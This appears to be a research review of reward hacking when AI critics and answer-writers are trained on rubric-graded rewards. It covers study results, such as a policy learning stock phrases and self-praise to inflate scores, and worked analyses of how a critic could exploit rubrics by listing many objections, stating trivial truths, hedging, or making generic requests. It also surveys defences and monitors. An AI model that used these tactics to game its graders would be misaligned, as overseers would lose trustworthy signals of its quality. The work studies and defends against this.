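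Good critiques of papers often refer to a particular table or section. If the pattern also holds for critics, a critic would discover early that a grader gives too much credit for such references. It would take longer to discover that a grader overrates critiques that praise themselves. The critic would therefore first find the shortcuts that look most like good criticism.

Once a policy has found a shortcut, how fast it spreads seems to depend on how easy the feature is to produce. The "feel free" ending went from 20% to 60% of outputs in 18 steps, while the three-part structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the "feel free" wording every time but the three-part structure only 66% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the structure spread. A language model can easily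 write "this flaw undermines the paper's central claim", so if a grader overvalued that sentence, it would probably spread throughout the critiques soon after the critic was first rewarded for it.

The damage depended on the bonus. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise instead lowered it to 36.1. With the bonuses for a stock phrase and a reassuring tone, the model scored 44.4 and 43.2, which was still above its starting score but lost most of the possible gain. On a test of instruction following, all three models trained with a bonus scored below the starting model.

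#### Finding the onset from the logs

A trainer with an ordinary grader has no separate clean score to watch. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that looks for hacking using only the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores a trainer would normally have. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often that shortcut appears in the outputs in between, and narrows down the training step where its use began to rise sharply.

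The best version dated the onset of hacking to within 4 to 16 steps in five of the six hacked runs. It was 82 steps off for the three-part structure, but that shortcut emerged so gradually that the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 across the 12 threshold combinations. A simpler monitor, which read three outputs from each of 16 steps and judged each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Comparing outputs over time evidently matters, because a friendly closing sentence looks harmless until nearly every answer has one.

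The agent was more reliable about when hacking occurred than about what form it took. In the HealthBench run with self-praise, another version of the agent got the timing wrong by only one step but wrongly labelled the shortcut a formatting template. The published results cover only runs in which hacking occurred, so they do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Planted biases are probably easier to detect than many real ones, because they leave words or structures that a program can count. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports signs of template-like shortcuts in training with an ordinary grader, so some natural hacking has this form. But a critic that learned to invent plausible objections would write a different one for each paper, leaving no repeated phrase for a program to count.

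### Why truth and importance are harder to verify

Consider three more items for the study of the breathing exercise:

- mentions the people who quit
- makes no false claim about the people who quit
- raises the objection that does the most damage to the main claim

A grader can check whether a critique mentions a particular point by reading the critique alone. To check for false claims, it also has to find the relevant passage in the paper. To judge which objection does the most damage, it also has to work out how well the paper's main claim would survive each objection, including any the critique leaves out.

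The most relevant evidence comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on scientific papers in astrophysics and machine learning. In one task, three models were given a description of an error that the researchers had inserted in a paper, and decided whether a review had detected it. This resembled checking an instance-specific item, and the models' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. In the other task, a similar panel classified problems that reviewers had raised in unaltered papers as real issues, false alarms or ambiguous. These verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, even though the models could read the full paper. The hardest distinction was between a real but minor issue and a spurious one, which involves both truth and importance.

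Low agreement means that some of the verdicts must be wrong, but a critic may not be able to exploit the errors. If the models disagree at random, their errors mostly add noise. The danger is greater if an individual grader consistently favors certain objections, such as those that sound technical.

Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared graders' verdicts with human labels for research reports. Of the 18 models tested, 16 did worse on items about logic than on items about format. GPT-5.4, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 95.1 on format, 91.0 on facts and 86.4 on logic, where guessing gives 50 and perfect verdicts give 100. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did equally well on logic and format, so the gap is not inevitable. However, Peng and colleagues had removed items that called for a subjective preference or for information the grader did not have.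 That filter would probably have removed many items about the importance of an objection.

*RubricEval* (2026), which tests graders on instruction following, found that they consistently struggled with items about a text's structure and items without clear-cut criteria, such as general quality requirements. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, graders and humans disagreed slightly more often about citation quality and the synthesis of information than about other items. They disagreed less often about mandatory items than about optional ones, which is reassuring if the mandatory items have the most weight. Neither benchmark involves critiques, and it is easier to say what a research report must contain than which objection to a paper is the most serious.

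A grader can check some claims in a critique by searching the text being critiqued. Reviewers often complain that a paper fails to explain something, and *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a model that checks such complaints against the full manuscript. To reject a complaint, the model must quote at least eight consecutive words from the manuscript, and a program confirms that they appear there. To uphold one, it must list at least three terms it searched for. A grader under these rules cannot reject a complaint on a general impression of the manuscript, though it can still misunderstand the passage it quotes.

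The model's instructions also tell it to ignore whether a complaint is important. For the blood-pressure study, it could confirm a complaint that the paper never explains why 14 people quit, and it would give the same verdict on a complaint that the paper never names the brand of the monitor.

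## How a critic can satisfy the rubric and still criticise badly

Even a perfect grader would not stop a critic from adding false objections that no rubric item penalises. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much such gaps in a rubric matter, using the medical run in which GPT-OSS-120B, an accurate grader, scored the answers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared the model's answers to 500 prompts before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not.

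The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by about 1.1 points, but every other score fell: conciseness by 2.9 points, relevance by 1.1 and correctness by 0.85. On the judges' scale, that drop in correctness is roughly one more false claim per answer. The average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

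Overall quality still fell less with a strong training grader than with a weak one. In a comparison of all four runs, it fell in medicine by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, so the strong medical run's gain on it is not independent evidence of progress. On HealthBench prompts, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model in 68% of the comparisons with a clear winner, but judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57%.

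All the judges were language models, and nobody asked doctors which answers they preferred. Mahmoud and colleagues checked how well the models agreed with experts on single items, but this does not show that the models compare whole answers well. "Rubric-free" is also slightly generous, because the judges' prompt named five qualities and included instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This standard is sensible, but it counts against the kind of answer that the training produced.

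### What the items reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics encouraged the model to add content but did little to discourage mistakes. They had a model sort 12,956 rubric items by what the grader had to check. Presence-based items, which reward a text for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based items, which reward a text for avoiding a fault, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. The last two rows of the table are absence-based.

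| What the item checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Makes no false statement | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a specified fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

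Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer could go wrong, so some imbalance is natural. Half of the weight is on items that reward an answer for stating the right fact, but these items don't penalize false sentences around it. The largest gain was in safety warnings, which a model can add with one stock sentence.

Among the same answers, those that met more presence-based items on a given prompt also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). This is consistent with models making more mistakes mainly because they say more.

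These are correlations, and the study did not test the explanation with a run that used different weights. The explanation also fits poorly with the results on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight is absence-based. But the model had trained on the other rubrics, and these judges saw no rubric, so the balance of HealthBench's items cannot explain the smaller fall. Length may be a simpler explanation, since answers to these prompts grew by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8.

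### From answers to critiques

Several rewards for critiques give more for merits than they subtract for false claims. ReviewBench's general rubrics offer up to 14 points for merits and subtract at most 2 for false claims. The coverage scores in Taechoyotin and Acuna's reward subtract nothing for them. One part of Fang and colleagues' reward gives a quarter of its points for each of four items: a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score. A critic who points out only a misprint therefore earns the same points for the weakness as one who finds a fatal error.

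A critic could exploit such rewards in at least four ways: raising many objections at once, stating only trivial truths, naming flaws without arguing for them, and making generic requests for more experiments. The analysis of each is based on the wording of published rubrics, mainly Cooper and colleagues' rubric for LMCA. Observations of trained critics follow.

### Many objections at once

Under LMCA's rules, adding an objection that fails does not lower the product of centrality and strength, so each extra objection gives a critic in training another chance to earn credit.

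Suppose a critic has only bad objections, and the grader wrongly credits each of them 10% of the time as a complete refutation. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* objections gets credit is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

For ten objections, this is 65%.

The single-issue score counteracts this, because a critique that raises several independent objections loses it. Cooper and colleagues give this score a quarter of the product's weight when they compare raters. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a trainer used the same ratio and added 0.25 to the reward of any critique that kept to one issue.

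| Bad objections | Chance of at least one credit | Average reward with the single-issue bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.65 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.88 |

A critic that usually makes one objection has no reason to try two. But the single-issue score falls to 0 at two objections and stays there, so a critic that starts with three or four scores higher with each one it adds. The bonus would have to be at least 0.55 to make one objection as rewarding as ten, and 0.9 to make it as rewarding as any number. With a bonus that large, keeping to one issue would matter almost as much as refuting the position, and a critic with two good objections would usually have to leave one out.

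Correctness doesn't deter the critic in this example, because it measures the proportion of a critique that is true, which is the same for one false objection as for ten. It helps only when the critique also contains something good. If a critic has a sound objection that refutes half of the position, for a product of 0.5, and adds nine bad ones of the same length, there is a 61% chance that the grader credits at least one of the nine as a complete refutation. This raises the average product to 0.81. Correctness drops from 1 to about 0.19, if the grader also takes one bad objection in ten to be true. Correctness would therefore need nearly 0.4 times the weight of the product to cancel the gain from the bad objections. That weight is realistic, but it restrains only critics that can already find good objections, and critics early in training usually can't.

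The dead weight criterion would not help however heavily it was weighted, because the rubric does not count bad arguments as dead weight. Even an irrelevant point may not count, because one of the rubric's tests is whether the critic seems to think the point is relevant. A critic could learn to signal this by writing that the point refutes the position.

A trainer could use LMCA's overall score instead, since raters may mark a critique down for errors and waffle. According to the rubric, these faults might halve the score of a perfect refutation. Even if their score were halved, the ten bad objections would still average 0.33, compared with 0.10 for a single one.

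The 65% figure assumes that the grader's errors are independent, but real errors are probably related. A grader that misreads the position may credit several bad objections or none. If it always credits all ten or none, ten objections have the same 10% chance of earning any credit as one does. But a critic learns which kinds of bad objection get credit, so its chance per objection would rise above 10%.

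Guessing can also earn a reward from a grader that makes no mistakes. If each of ten guesses has an independent 10% chance of being a sound objection, the grader will credit at least one 65% of the time. The critic then earns its reward legitimately, but the reader has to work out which of the ten objections are sound.

### Trivial truths

Giving weight to correctness discourages bad additions, but it also rewards trivial truths. "Blood pressure varies during the day" is true but doesn't weaken the study of the breathing exercise. If correctness adds 0.4 to the reward, a critique containing only this sentence gets 0.4 every time.

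A serious objection is riskier. Suppose it refutes the position completely with probability *p* and is otherwise false. Its average reward is 1.4*p*, which exceeds the 0.4 for a trivial objection only if *p* is above 29%. A critic whose serious objections succeed one time in five gets more reward from trivial ones, so it gets no practice at improving its serious ones. Shan and Shao use the term "criterion bleeding" for a similar problem in answers, where a model refuses reasonable requests to score well on safety.

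The incentive disappears if correctness earns nothing by itself and only multiplies the product of centrality and strength. But adding up separate scores is common. Fang and colleagues, for example, average a score for technical depth and a score for grounding. A note about a misprint in a table identifies a specific place and issue, so it could score well on grounding with hardly any depth.

LMCA's rubric also favours hedging within a serious objection. "The claim is false for these reasons" and "the claim may be false for these reasons" get the same strength score, because strength depends on the reasons, not the critic's confidence. The second version is less likely to be wrong, so it may score higher on correctness. A critic would therefore have reason to write "may" everywhere, even where it had a proof, and readers could no longer tell which objections it was confident about.

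### Flaws without arguments

A critic could also respond to the shortened argument for approval voting by writing, "The position gives no reason to believe that voters never have to vote strategically." Under LMCA's rubric, this critique should get full marks for correctness and clarity, and 0 for dead weight. It should also get full marks for centrality, because it attacks the only reason given for the position. Only its strength is close to 0, because the critic gives no reason to doubt the claim about strategic voting. A trainer who averaged these five scores, with dead weight reversed, would still give the critique about 0.8.

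A checklist can reward a bad critique when an item requires only that the critique dispute or mention something. Under the made-up checklist for approval voting, the grader correctly gave critique D four points out of ten for disputing the claim about strategic voting, although D contained no argument.

Some flaws need little explanation once a critic has named them. The first item in *ActReview*'s rubric for the point-cloud paper requires the critic to point out that an experiment has no numerical measures, and an author hardly needs an argument to see why that is a problem. But anyone can name a disputed philosophical premise, so a critique of one is valuable only if it gives a reason to reject the premise.

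Naming a flaw takes one sentence, so a critic can combine this method with the first and name a dozen flaws in the space of one argument.

### Requests for more experiments

LMCA's rubric would give a stock sentence such as "further experiments would strengthen the paper" a strength of about 0. A reward based on topics could score it much higher. Taechoyotin and Acuna's reward, for example, has separate scores for criticism, suggestions, methods and results. A critic could touch on all four by expanding the sentence to "the methods need further experiments, and the discussion of the results should cover their limitations".

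Training makes stock requests especially easy to learn because the same request can earn credit on thousands of prompts, while an objection to one paper's control group is useless for most other papers. In each group of sampled critiques, those with the request score higher than those without it. Once every critique in the group includes the request, the rubric item no longer affects their advantages. But by then the critic makes the request habitually, and nothing in the reward discourages it unless another item penalises stock phrases.

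### What trained critics have done

Evidence is mixed on whether trained critics produce long lists of objections, but the clearest figures suggest they don't. The table gives the average number of claims per diagnosis and the average score on the project's rubrics for *ActReview*'s critic and competing systems.

| System | Claims per diagnosis | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenReviewer-8B | 3.71 | 0.19 |
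| DeepReviewer-14B | 2.93 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.91 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.84 | 0.52 |
| RbtAct-8B | 2.67 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| *ActReview* after imitation | 1.74 | 0.59 |
| *ActReview* after reinforcement learning | 1.24 | 0.65 |

Listing more problems evidently did not guarantee a high score on these rubrics. The systems differ in many other ways, so the table does not show that making fewer claims raises the score. Unsurprisingly, the trained critic makes few claims, since its prompt always names one type of weakness.

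The hard constraints may have contributed too, since every extra claim could break one and lose the credit for the others. If each claim had a 10% chance of breaking a constraint, a critique with ten claims would lose all its credit 65% of the time. Fewer claims are not necessarily better, though. The trained critic now makes slightly fewer than the reference comments contain, so it may omit some valid ones. *ActReview* treats the number of claims as a sign of calibration rather than a measure of quality.

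OpenAI's CriticGPT is a reminder of the opposite risk, since versions that listed more bugs also invented more.

ReviewRL's reviews grew longer at the start of training. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes a reward for agents that write reviews and rebuttals, which adds 0.5 points if a text's length is between 2,000 and 10,000 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. This would stop extreme padding, but a critic could still write five times as much as it needed to, because a review at the top of the range gets the same bonus as one at the bottom. The reward also gives credit for including all the required sections, such as "Weaknesses" and "Questions", which is the simplest kind of presence-based check.

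Generic comments are common even without reinforcement learning. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated reviewing, lists overly positive and generic feedback among the known weaknesses of models not specially trained for the task. Training on human reviews does not necessarily fix this. In *ActReview*, a critic trained on raw reviews scored 0.27 for specificity, while one trained on the rewritten comments scored 0.96. OpenReviewer, which was trained on 79,000 expert reviews, scored 0.10 on the same measure. The measure is crude, but gaps this large probably reflect a real difference. A critic that starts out generic would make many stock requests, which a carelessly written rubric could then reinforce.

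It is less clear whether reinforcement learning made *ActReview*'s critic more generic. Its specificity score fell from 0.96 to 0.57, but if the measure adds up points over a whole diagnosis, some of that drop comes from the critic making fewer claims. Per claim, the score would have fallen only from 0.55 to 0.46.

Human annotators found no increase in the critic's technical errors after reinforcement learning, while the medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment became less accurate. The critic's rubrics contained items against stock complaints and repetition as well as the hard constraints, and its outputs became more selective instead of longer. Either difference, or the choice of task, could explain why the critic's errors did not increase. A critic that has to find the weakest point in a whole argument, without being told what type of weakness to look for, would have far more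 room to add objections.

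## Changing the rubric or the grader to resist exploitation

A stronger grader makes fewer mistakes that a critic can exploit, but it doesn't address faults that the rubric leaves out. Researchers have tried several other fixes, applied before training, during it, or when deciding when to stop. They tested these fixes on answers, biographies and code, so the comments below on critiques are mostly inference.

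### Attacking the rubric before training

A trainer can look for gaps in a rubric before a policy finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have a language model attack each rubric with bad answers. One of their examples is a question about the capital of France. If the rubric checks only for Paris, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, finds and closes such gaps in five steps:

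1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every item but has a serious defect, and describes the defect.
2. The grader checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric to detect the defect.
5. The grader checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a review model checks that the other valid items have survived.

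The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted change. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for every other role.

The main test used nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The table shows how often the better answer scored higher under each type of rubric, with ties counted as half.

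| Rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Repaired from descriptions of possible defects, without a bad answer | 71.7% |
| Repaired from answers with no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped much less than making it produce an answer that beats the rubric. The repairs hardly lengthened the rubrics, with the average on one benchmark going from 4.4 items to 4.7.

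Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 user questions, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 28.9% of comparisons before training, 30.2% after training on directly written rubrics, and 33.6% after training on repaired ones. Yang and colleagues call these results indirect evidence that the repairs reduce reward hacking.

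RubricArmor mainly addresses gaps in the rubric. It may also help a weak grader a little, because the grader needs to know less when a rubric item states the correct fact. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 71.5% on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

For a rubric on the breathing exercise study, an attacker could write the sound objection about the missing control group, then add nine false ones. If the critique got full marks, the repair model would add an item penalizing false objections. This seems a good way to find the simple tricks from the last section, since a strong model can easily produce all of them.

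It works less well when the quality judge can't recognise a bad critique. Suppose Claude Opus 4 were the quality judge for Aunt Dahlia's argument, and the attacker submitted the failed objection to the first premise. Opus 4 would probably rate the objection as sound, as it did when grading it, and the gap would remain. Rating a good objection as bad would do more harm, because the repair model would then rewrite the rubric to reject it.

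### Hiding part of the rubric during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same things at every training step, so a stock phrase that satisfies a common item pays off every time. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of items from the reward at each step. If *m*ⱼ is 1 when item *j* counts and 0 when it is hidden, the reward is the usual weighted share of the items that remain:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

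All responses to a prompt share the same hidden items, because GRPO would otherwise compare scores from different rubrics. At least three items remain. The method needs no extra grading, since the grader still judges the whole rubric in one call.

Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout shrinks every item's average contribution by the same proportion. It also adds noise, mostly for responses whose advantage comes from a single heavily weighted item. Suppose one response leads its group by four points on one item, and another leads by one point on each of four items. If every item has a 50% chance of counting, both have an average lead of two points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 points for the first response and 1 for the second. A shortcut that satisfies one item therefore gets a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as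 motivation, not as an established explanation.

The experiments trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, or proxy. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a "gold" grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's responses to questions from other benchmarks, using those benchmarks' rubrics. Claude cost at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to grade every training response.

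Without dropout, the largest medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. The next table gives the average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, after the decline began.

| Model size | Prompts | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
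| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains may be due to chance. Almost every figure comes from a single run, but the 4B medical model with half of the items hidden was trained twice. The first run scored 26.2 and the second scored 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout. The largest science gains, of 5 to 7 points, are more convincing.

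Dropout also did little to raise a model's peak score. The 8B science model peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half of the items hidden, and both then declined. Dropout is most useful when the trainer can't tell when to stop, since stopping at the 67.5 peak would still give a model about 10 points better than the average for steps 400 to 600 with dropout.

Near-duplicate items weaken the effect of dropout, because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut while another is hidden. If three items check the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and hides each group together. Its gold scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout's. The 2.8-point gain came from comparing the later of two runs of each method, and ordinary dropout did better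 in the earlier runs.

Dropout, which hides rubric items, addresses the grader's mistakes. With it, the share of items that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% for the 8B science model. But dropout can't make the policy avoid a fault that no item mentions.

The method may suit critiques less well. The medical and science rubrics had almost 30 items on average, so about 15 remained when half were hidden. Hiding 60% of the medical items gave a lower gold score than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining items no longer covered everything that mattered. The made-up checklist for approval voting has only four items. If "makes no false claim" is hidden, critique B gets the same score as critique C, even though B contains a false sentence that C leaves out. *Rubric Dropout* suggests exempting essential items from hiding but does not test this.

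Dropout could also make the rewards for some good critiques less reliable. A critique with one decisive objection often gets its advantage from a single heavily weighted rubric item, just as a critique that exploits a shortcut does. Its reward would therefore be noisier than that of a critique with several small merits.

### Adding items as the policy changes

If a policy has learned a trick that no rubric item penalises, the trainer can add an item against it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite AdvancedIF, a 2025 project on instruction following in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. AdvancedIF proposed extra items to counter this. Such items are simple to apply, but somebody has to notice the trick first.

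Rubric items that penalise exploitation need careful wording when they are applied to critiques. An item against self-praise could penalise the sentence "this flaw undermines the paper's central claim", which a critic should write when it is true. A better item would penalise that sentence only when the critique doesn't explain how the flaw undermines the claim.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) generates new rubric items during training. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into items with positive weights. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight items to the prompt's rubric. For example, a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide might reward only the statement that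 limewater turns milky. If two answers both state this but one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, comparing them can lead to an item against irrelevant detail.

The comparison below starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and human-written rubrics. The fixed list contains the same general requirements for every prompt. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user questions. The GPQA-Diamond scores come from separate runs on expert science and mathematics questions.

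| Training | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, length-controlled | Arena-Hard wins | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Plus a fixed list | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| Plus items from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Plus items from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

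Items from pairs did best in every column. Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points but did not change the length-controlled rate, so the judge may have been rewarding longer answers. With length controlled, items from pairs beat the fixed list by only 0.1 points. Their advantage on the other two tests is larger.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding rubric items. If true quality is a weighted sum of items, the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the items missing from the rubric. Adding a missing item lowers this limit, but adding a mistaken one doesn't. The weighted-sum assumption is doubtful for critiques, since a weighted sum can't represent the product of centrality and strength.

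In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) use rubrics that change during training to teach an agent to search the web and write research reports. For each question, a model first writes rubric items based on web search results, and these items stay in place throughout training. At every step, GPT-4.1 compares the agent's new reports and adds positive items for strengths and negative items for common faults. A negative item might, for instance, penalise copying passages word for word to score well on citations.

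To keep the rubric short, the method deletes added items on which all the reports get the same score, ranks the rest by how much the scores vary, and keeps only the top ones. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four report-writing benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the changing items from that of training in general.

Keeping the items whose verdicts vary most could be risky. *Rubric Dropout* tested POW3R, a method that gives such items more weight. On the medical prompts, POW3R's gold score was 27.0, below the 28.2 for ordinary training. This may be because an item's verdicts vary most while the policy is learning to exploit it. Shao and colleagues' method differs from POW3R, though, because they keep writing new items that could penalise the exploitation.

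Rubrics that change during training mostly fix gaps in the criteria, though an item against a trick that fools the grader can also compensate for the grader's mistakes. For critiques, they would probably be good at catching new kinds of padding. If an early critique makes one objection and a recent one adds six requests for more experiments, a model comparing them can easily detect the difference, but it still has to judge which critique is better. It might write an item against stock requests, or it might reward the recent critique for covering more weaknesses.

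### Checking one claim instead of a full rubric

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rubric with an adversarial critic, a second model that reads each text and names one likely failure. An external validator then checks whether the text has that failure. If it does, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise the critic gets 0 and the writer gets 1.

The method relies on the fact that a text meets every requirement only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. A perfect opponent would always find that requirement, so one check would be enough. Real opponents are imperfect, but they train alongside the writer, so they keep adapting to its current mistakes.

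One experiment trained models to write short biographies, with Wikipedia as the validator's source. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the results were as follows.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Checks every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Checks the opponent's choice | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

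The method gave a slightly higher share of correct facts with less than a fifth of the checks. The biographies also didn't become empty, which matters because a writer could win by making only safe statements. Instructions to write a set number of sentences probably helped. In a second experiment, on code, the method had the highest average scores of the methods compared while using 9% of the training data.

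If the validator is reliable, this method addresses both problems. Nobody has to list the possible failures in advance, and the reward doesn't depend on a language model's opinion of the whole text.

A trainer could use it for critiques in two ways. In the first, the critic would take the writer's place, and an opponent would look for a false claim in each critique. For the blood-pressure study, the opponent might pick the claim that the paper never mentions the 14 people who quit, which could be checked by searching the paper. This would discourage false claims, but a critique containing only "blood pressure varies during the day" would win every time because the statement is true.

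The critic could also take the opponent's place and earn a reward for each real error it finds in a paper. This is closer to a critic's job, and it gives no reward for a list of guesses. But the validator could confirm only errors it can look up or test, such as a total that doesn't match its table.

Conceptual arguments offer even less to check. Once somebody has specified the voters' preferences and beliefs, a computer could work out whether approving both Ann and Bea is ever the best vote, but no reference work or program can determine whether it is odd to say that only one of the two people without legs is unfree to walk. If a language model were the validator for such questions, the method would again depend on a grader's judgement.

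### Deciding when to stop

In the runs with a weak grader, stopping training at the right time would have avoided much of the damage, but the training reward kept rising and so didn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. It compares the probability the policy assigns to certain answers with and without the rubric in its prompt.

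They first show the policy the rubric and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. The policy then assigns a probability to every token in these answers, once with the rubric and once without it. If ℓ_with and ℓ_without are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}})$$

If a typical answer has an average log-probability of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, its gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric.

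Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reward from the panel of three strong models at 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap and the panel's reward stopped improving at about the same time, in the middle of training. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was closest to zero gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest training reward gave a panel reward 0.45% to 1.81% below it.

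The gap could also shrink if the policy became worse at using the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with the weak grader, and the quality of the answers written with the rubric stayed nearly constant. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either, because length grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

The self-internalization gap detects when a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric and is mostly exploiting the grader, but it doesn't detect omissions in the rubric itself. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing to the end, so a trainer relying on it would have continued, even though the judges without a rubric mostly preferred the untrained model.

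The same limit applies to critiques. If a rubric lists only the objections that reviewers raised, the gap can keep closing even if the critic misses every other objection.

### A reward for critiques that nobody has tested

The evidence so far suggests asking for one objection at a time, scoring its importance as a product, penalizing false claims, and regularly having experts rate the results without knowing the reward. No published experiment seems to have tried this combination.

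Each critique would be limited to a single objection and would get zero for adding a second, independent one. This removes the advantage of a long list. The trainer could use LMCA's rule for the single-issue score to decide what counts as one objection. To get several objections to the same position, the trainer could put the earlier ones in the prompt and ask for a new one.

For a single objection, the reward could be

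$$r = \text{centrality} \times \text{strength} - \lambda F$$

where *F* is 1 if the critique makes a significant false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. The table applies this to the critiques of approval voting with made-up grades and a penalty of 0.25. Critique E is new. It claims that approving two candidates cancels both votes.

| Critique | Centrality | Strength | False claim | Reward | Advantage |
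|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true but irrelevant | 0 | 1 | No | 0 | −0.59 |
| B: good example, false ending | 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.65 | +0.89 |
| C: the same example, no false ending | 1 | 0.9 | No | 0.90 | +1.46 |
| D: disagrees without an argument | 1 | 0 | No | 0 | −0.59 |
| E: false objection | 1 | 0 | Yes | −0.25 | −1.17 |

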